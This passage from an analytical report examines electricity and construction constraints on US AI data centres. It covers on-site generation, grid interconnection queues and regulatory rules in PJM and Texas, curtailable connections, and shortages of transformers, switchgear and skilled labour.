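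**Engines and fuel cells.** Utilities buy few reciprocating engines, which burn gas in cylinders like a car engine, so AI companies face less competition for them. High-speed models produce 0.5 to 4.5 MW each, and medium-speed models produce 5 to 20 MW. Holbrook and colleagues counted 12 manufacturers with large data-centre orders a year ago and 22 in September. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, plans to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level.

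Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it, which usually simplifies their air permits. Bloom Energy holds nearly all of the orders, about 3.8 GW. Google plans to install 900 MW of Bloom's cells in Wyoming, next to more than 1 GW of large turbines.

**Solar with batteries.** Solar needs no turbine or pipeline, and Newkirk and colleagues found it the cheapest choice at most American locations once they counted the value of opening early. But short circuits are harder to cut off at an off-grid site that has no engine or turbine. During a short circuit, an engine or turbine supplies five to ten times its normal current, which trips the circuit breakers. Electronic converters limit solar panels, batteries and fuel cells to about 1.2 to 2 times their normal current, so a site with only these sources needs extra equipment or a different protection system to cut off a fault reliably.

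**Nuclear power.** Restarting a closed reactor is quick by the nuclear industry's standards, but few are still intact enough to restart. Microsoft's agreement with the operator Constellation would bring back 835 MW at Three Mile Island in 2028. CSIS lists two other candidates, Palisades in Michigan (800 MW) and Duane Arnold in Iowa (600 MW). Operators can also raise the output of working reactors, by perhaps 3 GW nationally. Constellation announced it would invest $800 million to add 135 MW at two plants, or about $5.9 billion per gigawatt, which is similar to the price of on-site gas generation excluding fuel. The first reactors of several new designs should be finished around 2030, but CSIS expects early problems and no large contribution until the mid-2030s.

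### From orders to working plants

In September 2026, SemiAnalysis counted 75 GW of binding orders for on-site equipment to power AI, about 20 GW of which were placed in the second quarter. By the end of the year, on-site plants will power only about 3 GW of IT capacity in American data centres.

Other counts include projects at different stages of development. The IEA's November total, reported in Common Dreams' *Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers Set to Rise by 70% by 2030*, covers gas plants planned for American data centres. Kauf's presentation for the IEA, *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), counts on-site gas projects in the United States, including those only proposed. *The IEA Weighs in* gives a figure for on-site plants under construction, nearly all of them American.

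| What the source counts | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Planned gas plants for US data centres (IEA, November 2026) | 180 |
| Binding orders for on-site equipment (SemiAnalysis, September 2026) | 75 |
| US on-site gas projects, active and proposed (IEA, June 2026) | 47 |
| On-site plants under construction (IEA, April 2026) | 5.6 |
| US IT capacity running on on-site power by the end of 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | 3 |

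The middle of the table looks out of order, since a company should propose a project before ordering engines for it. The SemiAnalysis figure is more recent than the IEA's and includes equipment other than gas turbines. It comes from a database that the firm sells to investors and suppliers, so outsiders can't easily check it.

Equipment orders will also support less computing than their total capacity suggests, because an isolated site needs its own spare plants, while a grid's millions of customers share theirs. The IEA estimates that an on-site gas plant needs 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the load it serves. On that basis, 75 GW of equipment could supply 44 to 58 GW of data centres.

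OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is close to that range. The campus, which was about to start operating in September, has more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each, a total of at least 2,125 MW, for 1,400 MW of IT power. If cooling and losses bring the facility's load to about 1,700 MW, the margin is 25 percent.

The margin depends on the size of the machines. To supply 1,000 MW with 400 MW turbines, a site needs three running and a fourth in reserve, for a total capacity 60 percent above the load. With 4.25 MW engines, 236 can carry the load, and another 24 would give a 10 percent reserve. Small engines also let a site start computing before the whole plant is ready.

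Customers have made on-site power easier by accepting less reliability. Data centres traditionally aimed for 99.999 percent uptime, which allows about five minutes of failure a year. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, many of Meta's AI data centres have no backup generators and aim for 99 percent, which allows about 88 hours.

AI workloads make the engineering harder. At xAI's first Memphis site, power demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Such swings can twist and wear out a turbine's shaft, and xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to absorb them. Fuel cells similarly need supercapacitors, which release stored charge very quickly. SemiAnalysis estimates that a planned 2.45 GW fuel-cell plant in New Mexico would need about 1.6 GW of them. The largest existing supercapacitor installation is 58 MW.

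The New Mexico plant, part of Oracle's Project Jupiter, also shows that a site can have equipment on order but no fuel. Its gas pipeline was due to enter service on 15 August 2026 but had no approved route by then. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027. The developer of another campus, Nexus Hubbard, has applied for a permit for 5,230 MW of generation but has a gas contract for only about 750 MW. A firm gas contract is better evidence that a plant will run than a permit application is.

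In April the IEA expected 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants to power data centres by 2030, but doubted that they would be faster than the grid at large scale while turbines were in short supply. That doubt is reasonable for large turbines, but it has weakened since then because engine makers are expanding quickly and don't depend on the same factories. However, the IEA's estimate also allows for projects that fail for other reasons, and the gap between 75 GW and 3 GW leaves room for many of those.

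### Is electricity really scarce?

CSIS calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. It says that large cloud companies can't get enough power for the chips they already own, that some data centres in Northern Virginia face waits of up to seven years, and that developers care more about getting power soon than about its price. It cites xAI, which rented portable gas generators in Memphis at a much higher cost than grid power.

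The Virginia delays are weaker evidence of a power plant shortage than they seem, because a data centre can also wait years for a line or a substation. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* argues that the United States has enough energy but has difficulty connecting things to the grid. Generation and connection problems overlap, though, because new power plants also wait for connections. The xAI example is at least as good evidence against a power shortage as for one, because the company got its power by paying more.

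CSIS is also writing only about the United States. IFP, another Washington think tank, made a similar case in 2024. It argued that shortages of memory and chip packaging affect data centres everywhere, so power was the main technical barrier to building in the United States in particular. A company that can't find power in Virginia may be able to build in Brazil or the United Arab Emirates, so electricity can limit American compute while chips limit the world total.

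Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. The best reason to agree is that AI companies can afford faster ways to get power. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of computing can bring in $100 billion a year from selling access to AI models, at a gross margin above 90 percent. A $5 billion power plant would then pay for itself in about 20 days.

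That revenue figure can't apply to the whole industry, because across the 30 GW of AI capacity that existed in late 2025 it would come to $3 trillion a year, many times what AI companies earn. At the more cautious H100 rent of $2.40 an hour, a gigawatt of IT power would earn nearly $20 billion a year, so the plant costs about three months of that rent. Even then, few buyers would turn down a power plant because of its price.

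Electricity can be the binding limit on AI, although some people conclude that it can't because it is such a small share of the cost. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) puts the American AI industry's electricity bill in 2028 at about $23 billion, from 326 million MWh at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. But neither the price of electricity nor the quantity used shows whether a buyer can get another megawatt. An H100 uses less than $900 of electricity a year but can't run without it. In Pyltsov and Zeng's model market, computing became scarce and expensive at a site short of power while electricity stayed cheap.

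Electricity's small share of AI companies' costs can make a shortage last longer. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises until some users give it up. But doubling the price of electricity would barely reduce the number of GPUs that AI companies want to run, so most of the adjustment has to come from other electricity users or from new supply. The small share also means that AI companies can pay for new supply, though how soon they get it depends on factories, pipelines and builders.

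Paying for a faster option also works better for one buyer than for all of them. A company that buys a place in the turbine queue gets its turbine sooner, but the seller or the next bidder waits longer because the number of turbines stays the same. Total supply grows when an engine maker opens a new production line or when a data centre uses a type of machine that utilities don't want. Both are happening, which is good evidence for Epoch AI's view over two or three years, but neither helps a site that has idle chips this month.

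*Photons = Tokens* reaches a similar conclusion about 2024 with a different argument, but that argument doesn't work. Litowitz and colleagues start from the roughly 65 million MWh of electricity that American AI used in 2024. At 0.0005 watt-hours per token, that could produce 1.3 × 10¹⁷ tokens, or 44,500 a day for every person on Earth. They estimate that people used about 125 each per day. From this gap they infer that hardware deployment, not energy, was the binding constraint in 2024.

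However, AI hardware had already consumed the 65 million MWh, so none of it was left unused for lack of chips. At the assumed energy per token, the observed tokens would account for only about 0.2 million MWh, which leaves more than 99 percent of the electricity unexplained. The paper puts training at 30 to 40 percent of AI's electricity, which is far too little to fill the gap. Either the token count or the assumed energy per token is much too low, or some of the electricity went to work that the token count leaves out. A test of whether electricity was the limit would compare the power that sites could have drawn with the power that their chips needed. Chips may well have been the tighter limit in 2024, when packaging capacity was still small, but this calculation can't show it.

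Whether electricity limits American data centres for the rest of the decade depends mainly on how many on-site plants get built. Even if data centres received all the firm capacity that American grids are likely to add from 2027 to 2030, about 70 GW if the yearly gain rises from 15 to 20 GW, the additions that SemiAnalysis forecasts would need another 145 GW from on-site plants. With the IEA's margin for spares, that would require 190 to 250 GW of equipment, and only 75 GW is on order today. Manufacturers would have to sell another 115 to 175 GW, and developers would have to finish nearly all of the equipment by 2030. If the IEA's estimate of 15 to 27 GW from on-site plants is closer, electricity will limit American data centres to less than half of the growth that SemiAnalysis expects, unless a shortage of chips or something else limits them first.

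## Grid connection: queues, studies and flexible demand

A region with spare generating capacity can still be unable to serve a new data centre if its lines and transformers can't carry the extra power. According to Works in Progress, xAI's first Memphis site could draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines while it waited for a larger connection.

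Electricity spreads over every available path between a power plant and a customer. How much takes each path depends on the line's reactance, a measure of how strongly the line opposes alternating current. A standard approximation is

flow = (θ₁ − θ₂) / x,

where x is the line's reactance, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the voltage angles at its two ends, which show how far one end is ahead of the other in the current's cycle. Suppose two lines, each rated at 100 MW, run from a group of power plants to a town, and one has twice the reactance of the other. The angles at the ends are the same for both, so the line with the lower reactance carries two-thirds of the power. It is full when the town draws 150 MW, although the other line is still half empty.

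Planners also require the grid to survive the loss of any one line, which lowers the safe total to 100 MW. If the town already uses 70 MW at its peak, a data centre can draw only 30 MW, no matter how many power plants are at the other end of the lines.

### From application to energisation

The details of interconnection differ between regions, but a large data centre goes through roughly the same six steps everywhere.

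1. Application. The developer tells the utility where the site is, how much power it wants and when. In Texas, a site of more than 75 MW must prove that it controls its land, pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and disclose any similar requests it has made elsewhere, as Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections* explains.
2. Power-flow study. Engineers add the site to a computer model of the grid at peak demand and calculate the flow on every line. They repeat the calculation with individual lines and transformers out of service, and check that the grid stays stable if the site's demand changes suddenly.
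3. Upgrade list. Each overloaded part needs a remedy, such as heavier wire, a larger transformer or a new line, and each remedy has an estimated cost.
4. Cost allocation. The developer normally pays for equipment that serves only its own site. Upgrades to the shared network are more contentious, because other customers may end up paying for them.
5. Construction. The developer signs an agreement, and the utility orders the equipment and builds the upgrades. A shortage of transformers can make this step much longer.
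6. Energisation. The grid operator makes its final checks and lets the site draw power.

The study depends on data that developers often get wrong. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, asks each large customer for a model of how its equipment will behave during a disturbance. In an August presentation to the state's utility commission, ERCOT (2026) reported that about 18 percent of the 290 models it had reviewed were acceptable at first.

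The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs a grid in the central United States, has proposed a formula for sharing the cost of grid upgrades. Other customers would pay for shared upgrades up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is lower, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). The new customer would pay the rest over up to 40 years. The $25 million cap applies to any site above 50 MW, so a 300 MW data centre that needed $100 million of shared upgrades would pay $75 million.

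Each grid connection study assumes that projects earlier in the queue will go ahead and pay for their upgrades. If a developer withdraws after seeing its upgrade bill, engineers may have to redo the studies for projects later in the queue, which can upset those projects' plans. In an extreme case described by Works in Progress, a restudy raised the upgrade bill for a 242 MW wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was running.

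### How long the wait is

Power plants and large loads, such as data centres, wait in separate queues. Each needs a study of how its output or demand will affect the grid. The best-known statistics describe power plants. Works in Progress reports that the median plant waited less than 20 months for interconnection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. For agreements signed in 2023, the paperwork and studies between request and agreement took a median of 34 months.

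For large loads, the evidence comes from particular regions. CSIS's figure of up to seven years is for the worst delays in Northern Virginia. Texas has a more precise timetable. A project that applied by the July 2026 deadline should learn in April 2027 how much power it can have, and ERCOT plans to publish the final list of grid upgrades that autumn. Study and planning therefore take over a year, more than half the time the fastest developers need to build a data centre. Sites that need the upgrades then have to wait for them to be built.

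### Why a queue overstates demand

In October 2025, developers were requesting 143.5 GW of grid connections for data centres in Texas. By August 2026, the queue for all large loads exceeded 474 GW, and data centres made up about 90 percent of it, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Data-centre requests had therefore roughly tripled in less than a year, to about 427 GW. The IEA expects about 240 GW of data centres worldwide in 2030, so most of the Texas projects can't be built anywhere near as soon as their developers have requested.

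Many requests are speculative. A developer may apply before it has a customer, a lender or a firm plan, because a place in the queue is valuable if a customer appears later. Other requests are duplicates. A company that wants one 300 MW site might apply in five places and build wherever it can connect earliest, which puts 1,500 MW in the queues for 300 MW of real demand.

A low fee makes filing extra applications sensible. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs a 100 MW site about $543 million, so an extra application that costs $100,000 is worth filing even if it has only a 1 in 5,000 chance of saving a year. Land, engineering and financial security add to the cost of a serious application, but a developer can often put off most of that spending.

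Long queues also cause further delays. Works in Progress points out that developers file more requests as insurance when the wait and the cost are harder to predict, and those requests slow the studies further. Developers have withdrawn 72 percent of the connection requests filed since 2000. The article suggests auctioning places in a fast-track study group, because developers know better than officials how likely their projects are to succeed and would bid accordingly.

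When ERCOT sorted the Texas requests in September, most of them failed to qualify for its first group study.

| Provisional class | Projects | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Base load (capacity preserved from earlier studies) | 204 | 66.4 |
| Studied load (to receive whatever the grid can support) | 158 | 127.9 |
| Excluded from the first study | 373 | 302.2 |

Excluded projects account for about 61 percent of the gigawatts. Some of them may be sound but less advanced, so exclusion doesn't prove that a request was speculative. Some projects that qualified may still never open. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Texas utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

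The grid connection limit on effective compute should include only the power that sites will be able to draw by the date in question. The connection queue is a poor forecast of demand and doesn't measure how much power the lines can carry.

### Federal rules and PJM

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states, while the states regulate the sale of electricity to final customers. A data centre needs both transmission and a retail supply, and this division of authority has shaped most of the recent disputes.

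On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to show that their rules for large loads were adequate or propose new ones. It raised five issues, as Holland & Knight explain:

- clear procedures for applications and studies
- protection for other customers from the cost of upgrades
- rules for data centres that share a site with a power plant
- services for customers who can reduce their demand
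- joint studies of new loads and the generators that will serve them

The orders gave the Trump administration less than it wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). But FERC commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would dictate solutions if grid operators failed to produce them (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

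PJM had already sought a stricter rule that would let it cut off new large loads first in a shortage if they had not brought matching generation. FERC rejected that part of PJM's plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). For now, state officials decide whether data centres lose power before homes do. FERC did let PJM start a registry of large customers (FOX 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*).

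On 16 November, PJM filed a proposal with FERC for a "Fast Energization Process", which would study large loads of 50 MW or more together with new power plants in a single 12-month cycle. PJM says this should take half as long as the current process, but it expects to accept the first applications only in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). The first studies would therefore finish around the end of 2028, and any upgrades would come after that. Even if FERC approves the plan, it will do little for sites that hope to open before 2029.

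The proposal would also limit the on-site generation a customer can subtract from its grid demand to 50 MW, with some exemptions. A 250 MW site with 200 MW of turbines would then count as 200 MW of demand instead of 50 MW. The earlier formula adds all on-site power to the grid connection limit, so it would overstate what such a site could run unless PJM had approved service for 200 MW.

Other regions have proposed different rules. ISO New England would require customers who want firm service to bring new power supplies, while California would leave local utilities in charge of connections. FERC still has to decide on all six operators' proposals.

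The economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive doubt this approach will work. Mondaq's *"Large Loads"—Meaning Data Centers—Won't Wait* (2026) summarises their argument that regional grid operators are neither independent nor disinterested, and that regulators designed the system for public utilities, not for a huge and risky new industry. They expect developers to keep finding ways around the system, such as off-grid power. PJM's timetable supports their point about speed, since an engine plant ordered today could be running before PJM completes its first fast-track study.

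### Texas and Batch Zero

FERC's orders did not cover ERCOT, whose grid lies within Texas and is regulated mainly by the state. ERCOT used to study large loads one at a time, with a process built for 40 to 50 projects. It received 225 new requests in 2025, according to KSAT's *As data centers jostle to get on Texas' grid* (2026). Newer projects nearby often made a study out of date before it was finished.

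Under the new process, ERCOT studies all eligible projects together and divides the available transmission capacity among them. The first group is called Batch Zero. "Base load" projects, which had made enough progress by July 2026, keep the capacity that earlier studies gave them. "Studied load" projects may receive all the capacity they requested, part of it, or none until a later batch, as ERCOT (2026) explained when the rules took effect in June.

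A partial allocation can grow later. In an example from ERCOT's Jeff Billo, a developer asks for 500 MW in 2028 but gets only 100 MW, the most the grid can reliably supply until an upgrade is finished in 2030. The developer then gets the full 500 MW. At 1.31 kW per H100, that is enough for about 76,000 GPUs at first and 382,000 after the upgrade.

Texas has been less strict about deposits. The utility commission proposed a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt but dropped it from the final rule in September (DiGangi 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). The fee for a 100 MW request would have been $5 million. Under the Carnegie estimate, an extra application would then have needed about a 1 in 100 chance of saving a year to be worthwhile, instead of 1 in 5,000. The fee would have discouraged many duplicate applications but also hurt small developers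 with good projects.

Customers must still post financial security, but they can recover what remains after the utility deducts what they owe. Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026) points out that they can also fall two years behind schedule before the utility must report their capacity as unused. During that time, a line can have spare capacity that no other site may use. A standard contract proposed in November would set a minimum bill based on the peak demand a customer reserves, which would make holding unused capacity more expensive. It would also let ERCOT reallocate capacity in certain circumstances.

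On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking connections. In response, ERCOT paused the Batch Zero study, which had barely begun, and stopped approving the energisation of data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. Seventeen sites due to start by the end of 2026 had completed every other step, so this approval alone was holding back the compute that their lines and equipment could support. The sites' combined peak demand over five years is 6,608 MW, enough for about 5 million H100s if all of it went to AI.

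The audit's wider effect could be larger. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated that it could delay 49.8 GW of data-centre load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Much of that load was years from coming online, so a pause of a few months may not delay it much.

The pause on grid approvals still appears to be in force, although the state resumed issuing environmental permits to data centres in November. According to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026), ERCOT says 95 percent of the projects in the audit have responded. ERCOT must file its findings by 10 December, and the commission will discuss them on 17 December. In August ERCOT kept its April 2027 date for the Batch Zero results but said it did not yet know how the delay would affect the timetable.

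### Peak and average demand

A grid connection has to carry a site's highest demand, even if that lasts only a few hours. Suppose a data centre draws 100 MW for four hours a day and 80 MW for the other 20. Its average demand is

(4 × 100 + 20 × 80) / 24 = 83.3 MW,

but it needs a 100 MW connection. A battery that supplies 10 MW during the four busy hours cuts this to 90 MW. The battery needs to hold 40 MWh, and it can recharge at 2 MW during the rest of the day if losses are ignored. Postponing 10 MW of computing has the same effect. With enough storage or postponed work, the connection could shrink to 83.3 MW but no further, because the site still needs the same energy each day.

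A site that draws 100 MW all day, as it might during a long training run, has no hours of lower demand in which to recharge a battery or make up delayed computing.

Butt, Fatima and Li (2026), in *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers*, measured how far a developer could reduce its connection with solar panels, batteries and postponed work. Their August study finds the smallest connection, P_IC, that satisfies

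load after postponement − solar power used − battery discharge + battery charging ≤ P_IC

in every hour, without spending more than a fixed budget on panels and batteries. It then looks for the cheapest equipment that achieves the same connection size. The main tests use a demanding day for each month, and a further test covers all 8,760 hours of a year and gives similar trends.

A budget of $100 million shrinks the grid connection by only about 6 percent for a site with steady demand and by 13.3 percent for a site whose demand varies more during the day. The reduction for the steady site exceeds 10 percent if the model uses average sunshine for each month, but that assumption is too optimistic for a connection that has to work on cloudy days.

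Postponing a small amount of work can replace a large part of the battery. With a $10 million budget and no flexible work, a 15.3 MWh battery cuts the grid connection by 4.43 percent in the model. If the site can delay 5 percent of its load by up to an hour, a 4.87 MWh battery cuts it by 4.84 percent. The first $10 million therefore provides most of the benefit available for $100 million, if the two results describe similar sites.

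In the earlier worked example, a 6 percent saving would let the 100 MW connection serve a site with a peak load of 106 MW. The site could then run about 4,900 H100s beyond the original 76,300.

### Rearranging the local network

Utilities can also free up grid capacity for a data centre by operating their existing equipment differently. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (Fatima and Li, 2026) compares this with measures the data centre can take itself. The October study models a local distribution network with 116 connection points and calculates the largest data centre that one point could support over a day without exceeding any voltage or current limit.

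In the model, the utility can lower the network's voltage within the permitted range, which reduces the power that some ordinary appliances draw. It can also open and close switches so that a different substation supplies part of the network. The data centre can delay some of its work and use its backup batteries, as long as it keeps an emergency reserve.

| Flexibility used | Increase in IT power at the constrained point |
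|---|---|
| Data centre only | 2.1–5.4% |
| Utility only | 42.5–45.0% |
| Both | 45.9–50.8% |

With all the measures in use, the site's IT power rises from about 10.5 MW to between 15.3 and 16.0 MW, depending on whether the site trains models, answers users or does both. Nearly all of the utility's contribution comes from switching, which lets it use spare capacity at the neighbouring substation. Lowering the voltage adds little.

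Not every site is likely to gain this much. Fatima and Li found that the benefits depend strongly on location, and a site whose neighbouring substations are full would gain much less. The model covers only a local network and a data centre of at most 16 MW. A campus that needs hundreds of megawatts normally connects to high-voltage transmission lines, which have different limits.

### Connections that the operator can curtail

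In both studies, the data centre completes all its work within a short time. A larger increase is possible if the site agrees to give up some computing when the grid is congested. Planners size the grid for a few extreme hours, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. In 2024, 42 percent of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time, according to Works in Progress.

Texas now gives each studied load two limits, according to Mondaq's *PUCT Approves "Batch Zero" Framework* (2026). The site can draw up to the first limit at any time. It can draw up to the second, its full requested demand, only if it lets ERCOT curtail it or builds its own generation. Other regions have adopted or proposed similar services.

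| Service | What the customer accepts | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable load (ERCOT) | Follows ERCOT's instructions at all times, including cuts | Power above its firm limit before upgrades are finished |
| Three new services (PJM, proposed) | Cuts demand within five minutes; suspension for 120 days after one failure, loss of service after two | An earlier connection |
| Conditional service (SPP) | Interruptible supply for up to seven years | A connection while it waits for firm service |
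| Price-adaptive service (SPP, proposed) | Drops to zero when the local price exceeds $25 per MWh | Interruptible supply where no upgrades are needed |

If the lines serving Billo's 500 MW developer could carry only 100 MW for 200 hours of the year and the full 500 MW the rest of the time, a firm connection would limit the site to 100 MW all year. A curtailable connection would let it use another 400 MW for the other 8,560 hours, enough to run about 305,000 more H100s. The site would lose that 400 MW for 200 hours, or 80,000 MWh, which is 1.8 percent of the energy it would use running at 500 MW all year.

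AI companies have good reason to dislike curtailment. At $2.40 per GPU-hour, each megawatt-hour cut from a site of H100s costs about $1,830 in lost computing, many times the price of the electricity. Ordinary payments for reducing demand would not cover that loss. SPP's $25 trigger looks especially unattractive because prices on many grids exceed it in ordinary hours. A sudden cut can also interrupt a training job running across thousands of chips.

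A company waiting for an upgrade has to compare curtailment with having no additional power. In the Texas example, the 200 hours of cuts would cost about $147 million a year in lost computing, while the extra power would support about $6.3 billion of computing in the remaining hours. The engineer Savalia (2026), in *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, therefore expects customers who arrive ready to reduce their demand to get power sooner. Batteries or on-site generators can cover some of the cuts, and offline jobs can wait. Meta's 99 percent uptime target already allows for interruptions of a similar order.

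This argument depends on curtailment staying rare, which ERCOT doesn't promise. If many data centres take curtailable connections on the same lines, the lines will be full more often and each site will lose more hours. A developer therefore needs a curtailment forecast that accounts for future data centres nearby. Lenders may also want a cap on curtailed hours before they finance billions of dollars' worth of chips.

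## Materials and construction: transformers, switchgear, buildings and labour

A data centre with an approved grid connection still can't use the power until it has equipment to bring the voltage down. Transmission lines carry electricity at a hundred thousand volts or more, and a server's power supply takes a few hundred. The materials and construction limit covers all the equipment between the two, the building, and the people who assemble them.

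A data centre can't open if it lacks batteries, transformers or circuit breakers. Yet each accounts for less than 10 percent of the cost of building one, according to Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site that summarised a Bloomberg report.

Suppose transformers make up $50 million of a $1 billion building. A 50 percent surcharge on them would add $25 million, while a year's delay costs a 100 MW site about $543 million in the Carnegie model. Almost any developer would pay the surcharge, but while factories are full, the extra money mostly moves one buyer ahead of another, as it does with gas turbines.

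### From the transmission line to the server

A transformer has two coils of wire around a steel core. Alternating current in the first coil magnetises the core back and forth, and the changing field drives a current in the second. A second coil with a tenth as many turns delivers a tenth of the voltage and ten times the current. For the three-phase supply that large sites use,

current = power / (√3 × voltage),

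if voltage and current rise and fall together. A 100 MW site draws about 250 amps at 230,000 volts, 1,670 at 34,500 volts and 120,000 at 480 volts. Losses in a cable rise with the square of the current, so power has to travel most of the way at high voltage. In the grid-connected design that Newkirk and colleagues model, it crosses the campus at 34,500 volts and drops to 480 only in the data hall.

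A site therefore needs a few very large transformers at its substation and many smaller ones near the servers. It also needs high-voltage circuit breakers, lower-voltage switchgear, backup batteries, usually diesel generators, and heavy copper or aluminium conductors to connect them. Meta's main switchboards carry about 3 MW each, including power for cooling, so a 100 MW site built the same way needs at least 34 of them.

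A transformer's core is a stack of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel. Its crystals line up in one direction, so little energy is lost when the magnetic field reverses, which happens 120 times a second on an American grid. Newkirk and colleagues list this steel, grid transformers and high-voltage breakers among the products that often have backlogs of several years. Extra copper for the coils doesn't help a factory that is waiting for steel, so a transformer maker's output is also limited by its scarcest input.

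A small part can delay a large transformer. Large transformers have a tap changer, a switch that adjusts how many turns of a coil are in use to keep the output voltage steady when the grid's voltage drifts. The tap changer's conductors pass through metal in insulated sleeves called bushings. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, report that buyers now face waits of three to five years for tap-changer bushings from the manufacturer Reinhausen, and that these parts delay the rest of the high-voltage equipment.

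### Waiting times and slow factories

| Item | Waiting time |
|---|---|
| Switchgear | 45–80 weeks (10 to 18 months) |
| Power transformers | 128–144 weeks (2.5 to 2.8 years) |
| Main equipment lines at GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric | 3–4 years |
| Tap-changer bushings | 3–5 years |

The figures for switchgear and transformers are rough because they come from a vendor's blog post, Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*. The others come from Knuhtsen and colleagues, who add that waits have stabilised somewhat over the past year.

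A large data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. A developer who ordered transformers on the day construction began would finish the building about a year before they arrived, and could not open it without them. The big cloud companies therefore order transformers and switchgear while still planning a site.

American electricity use hardly grew for nearly two decades, so transformer manufacturers had little reason to expand and their factories stayed small. An expansion now takes two to three years. Hitachi Energy announced a new plant in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 and doesn't expect to open it until 2028.

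Manufacturers also have reason to fear building too much. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that only 50 to 60 percent of planned data-centre capacity will come online. A manufacturer that expanded to supply every announced project could end up with nearly twice the factory capacity it needed. Knuhtsen and colleagues think suppliers have little to worry about, because most cancelled projects had never ordered equipment and, if a real buyer drops out, the next one in the queue takes its place.

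That queue protects an existing factory better than a new one. Suppose a manufacturer has four years of orders and doubles its output after two. It would finish the remaining two years' worth in one, then need new orders at twice the old rate. Deposits move some of this risk to the buyer. For on-site power equipment, buyers now commonly pay 10 to 15 percent in advance to hold a place in the queue, which shuts out developers with less cash.

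### A late transformer in megawatts and chips

A hypothetical 200 MW site needs three 100 MW transformers so that it can carry its full load if one fails. Two arrive on time and the third is a year late. If one of the two failed during that year, the other could carry only 100 MW, so the site can safely run only 100 MW of load until the third arrives. At 1.31 kW per H100, that is enough for 76,300 GPUs instead of 152,700.

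The owner could run all 200 MW on two transformers. If one failed, half the site would stop, possibly until a replacement arrived. Companies that train models may accept this risk more readily than a bank would, since many of them already tolerate lower reliability to start earlier.

A shortage of smaller equipment delays less capacity. If four of the 34 switchboards at a 100 MW site are late, the other 30 can carry 90 MW, enough for 68,700 H100s, and the rest of the site can open in stages as each remaining board arrives.

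### Buildings and crews

The shell of a data centre can go up quickly. In March 2025 the developer DataOne planned to take four months to deliver the first 50 MW of a New Jersey campus for Nebius, which rents out AI computing. It used precast materials and extensive prefabrication, but late deliveries from a few suppliers added two months. Knuhtsen and colleagues recount that satellite images then showed that installing the electrical and cooling systems took far longer than building the shell. By mid-December about 25 MW was running, compared with the 100 MW DataOne had promised by the end of the year. If those figures refer to the whole facility's load, the missing 75 MW would have powered about 57,000 H100s.

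The 50 MW building eventually took 10 to 11 months, which is still faster than the world average of 18 months that the property firm JLL gives for a building of that size. IREN's chief executive quotes the JLL figure in Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). IREN says one of its own sites took about 14 months to go from groundworks to a tested cluster of GB300s.

Much of the work needs electricians, pipefitters and other skilled trades. About 1,200 tradespeople a day worked on one site near Atlanta, according to AJC's *Georgia has no peers for data center construction* (2026). The Atlanta area had nearly 2.9 GW under construction in the first half of 2026, more than any other American market, so many sites there compete for the same crews. Introl puts the shortage of construction workers at 439,000, but that figure covers the whole construction industry and doesn't measure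 the shortage of electricians at data centres.

Buildings are also getting larger. Cleanview (2026), a firm that tracks American energy projects, counts 1,419 data centres in operation, with a total capacity of 65 GW, and 571 under construction, with a total of 58 GW. The average new building will therefore draw about 102 MW, compared with 46 MW for those already running.

Remote sites also have to house their workers. Companies building in Abilene pay inflated wages and provide housing on site. In Norway, the cloud company Nscale moored a floating hotel near its data centre at Glomfjord (ServerNews, *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода*, 2026). The site is about six months late, with 6.4 of 30 MW running. A fire there destroyed electrical distribution equipment in December 2025, but temporary generators kept the cooling running, so the fire caused no serious delay.

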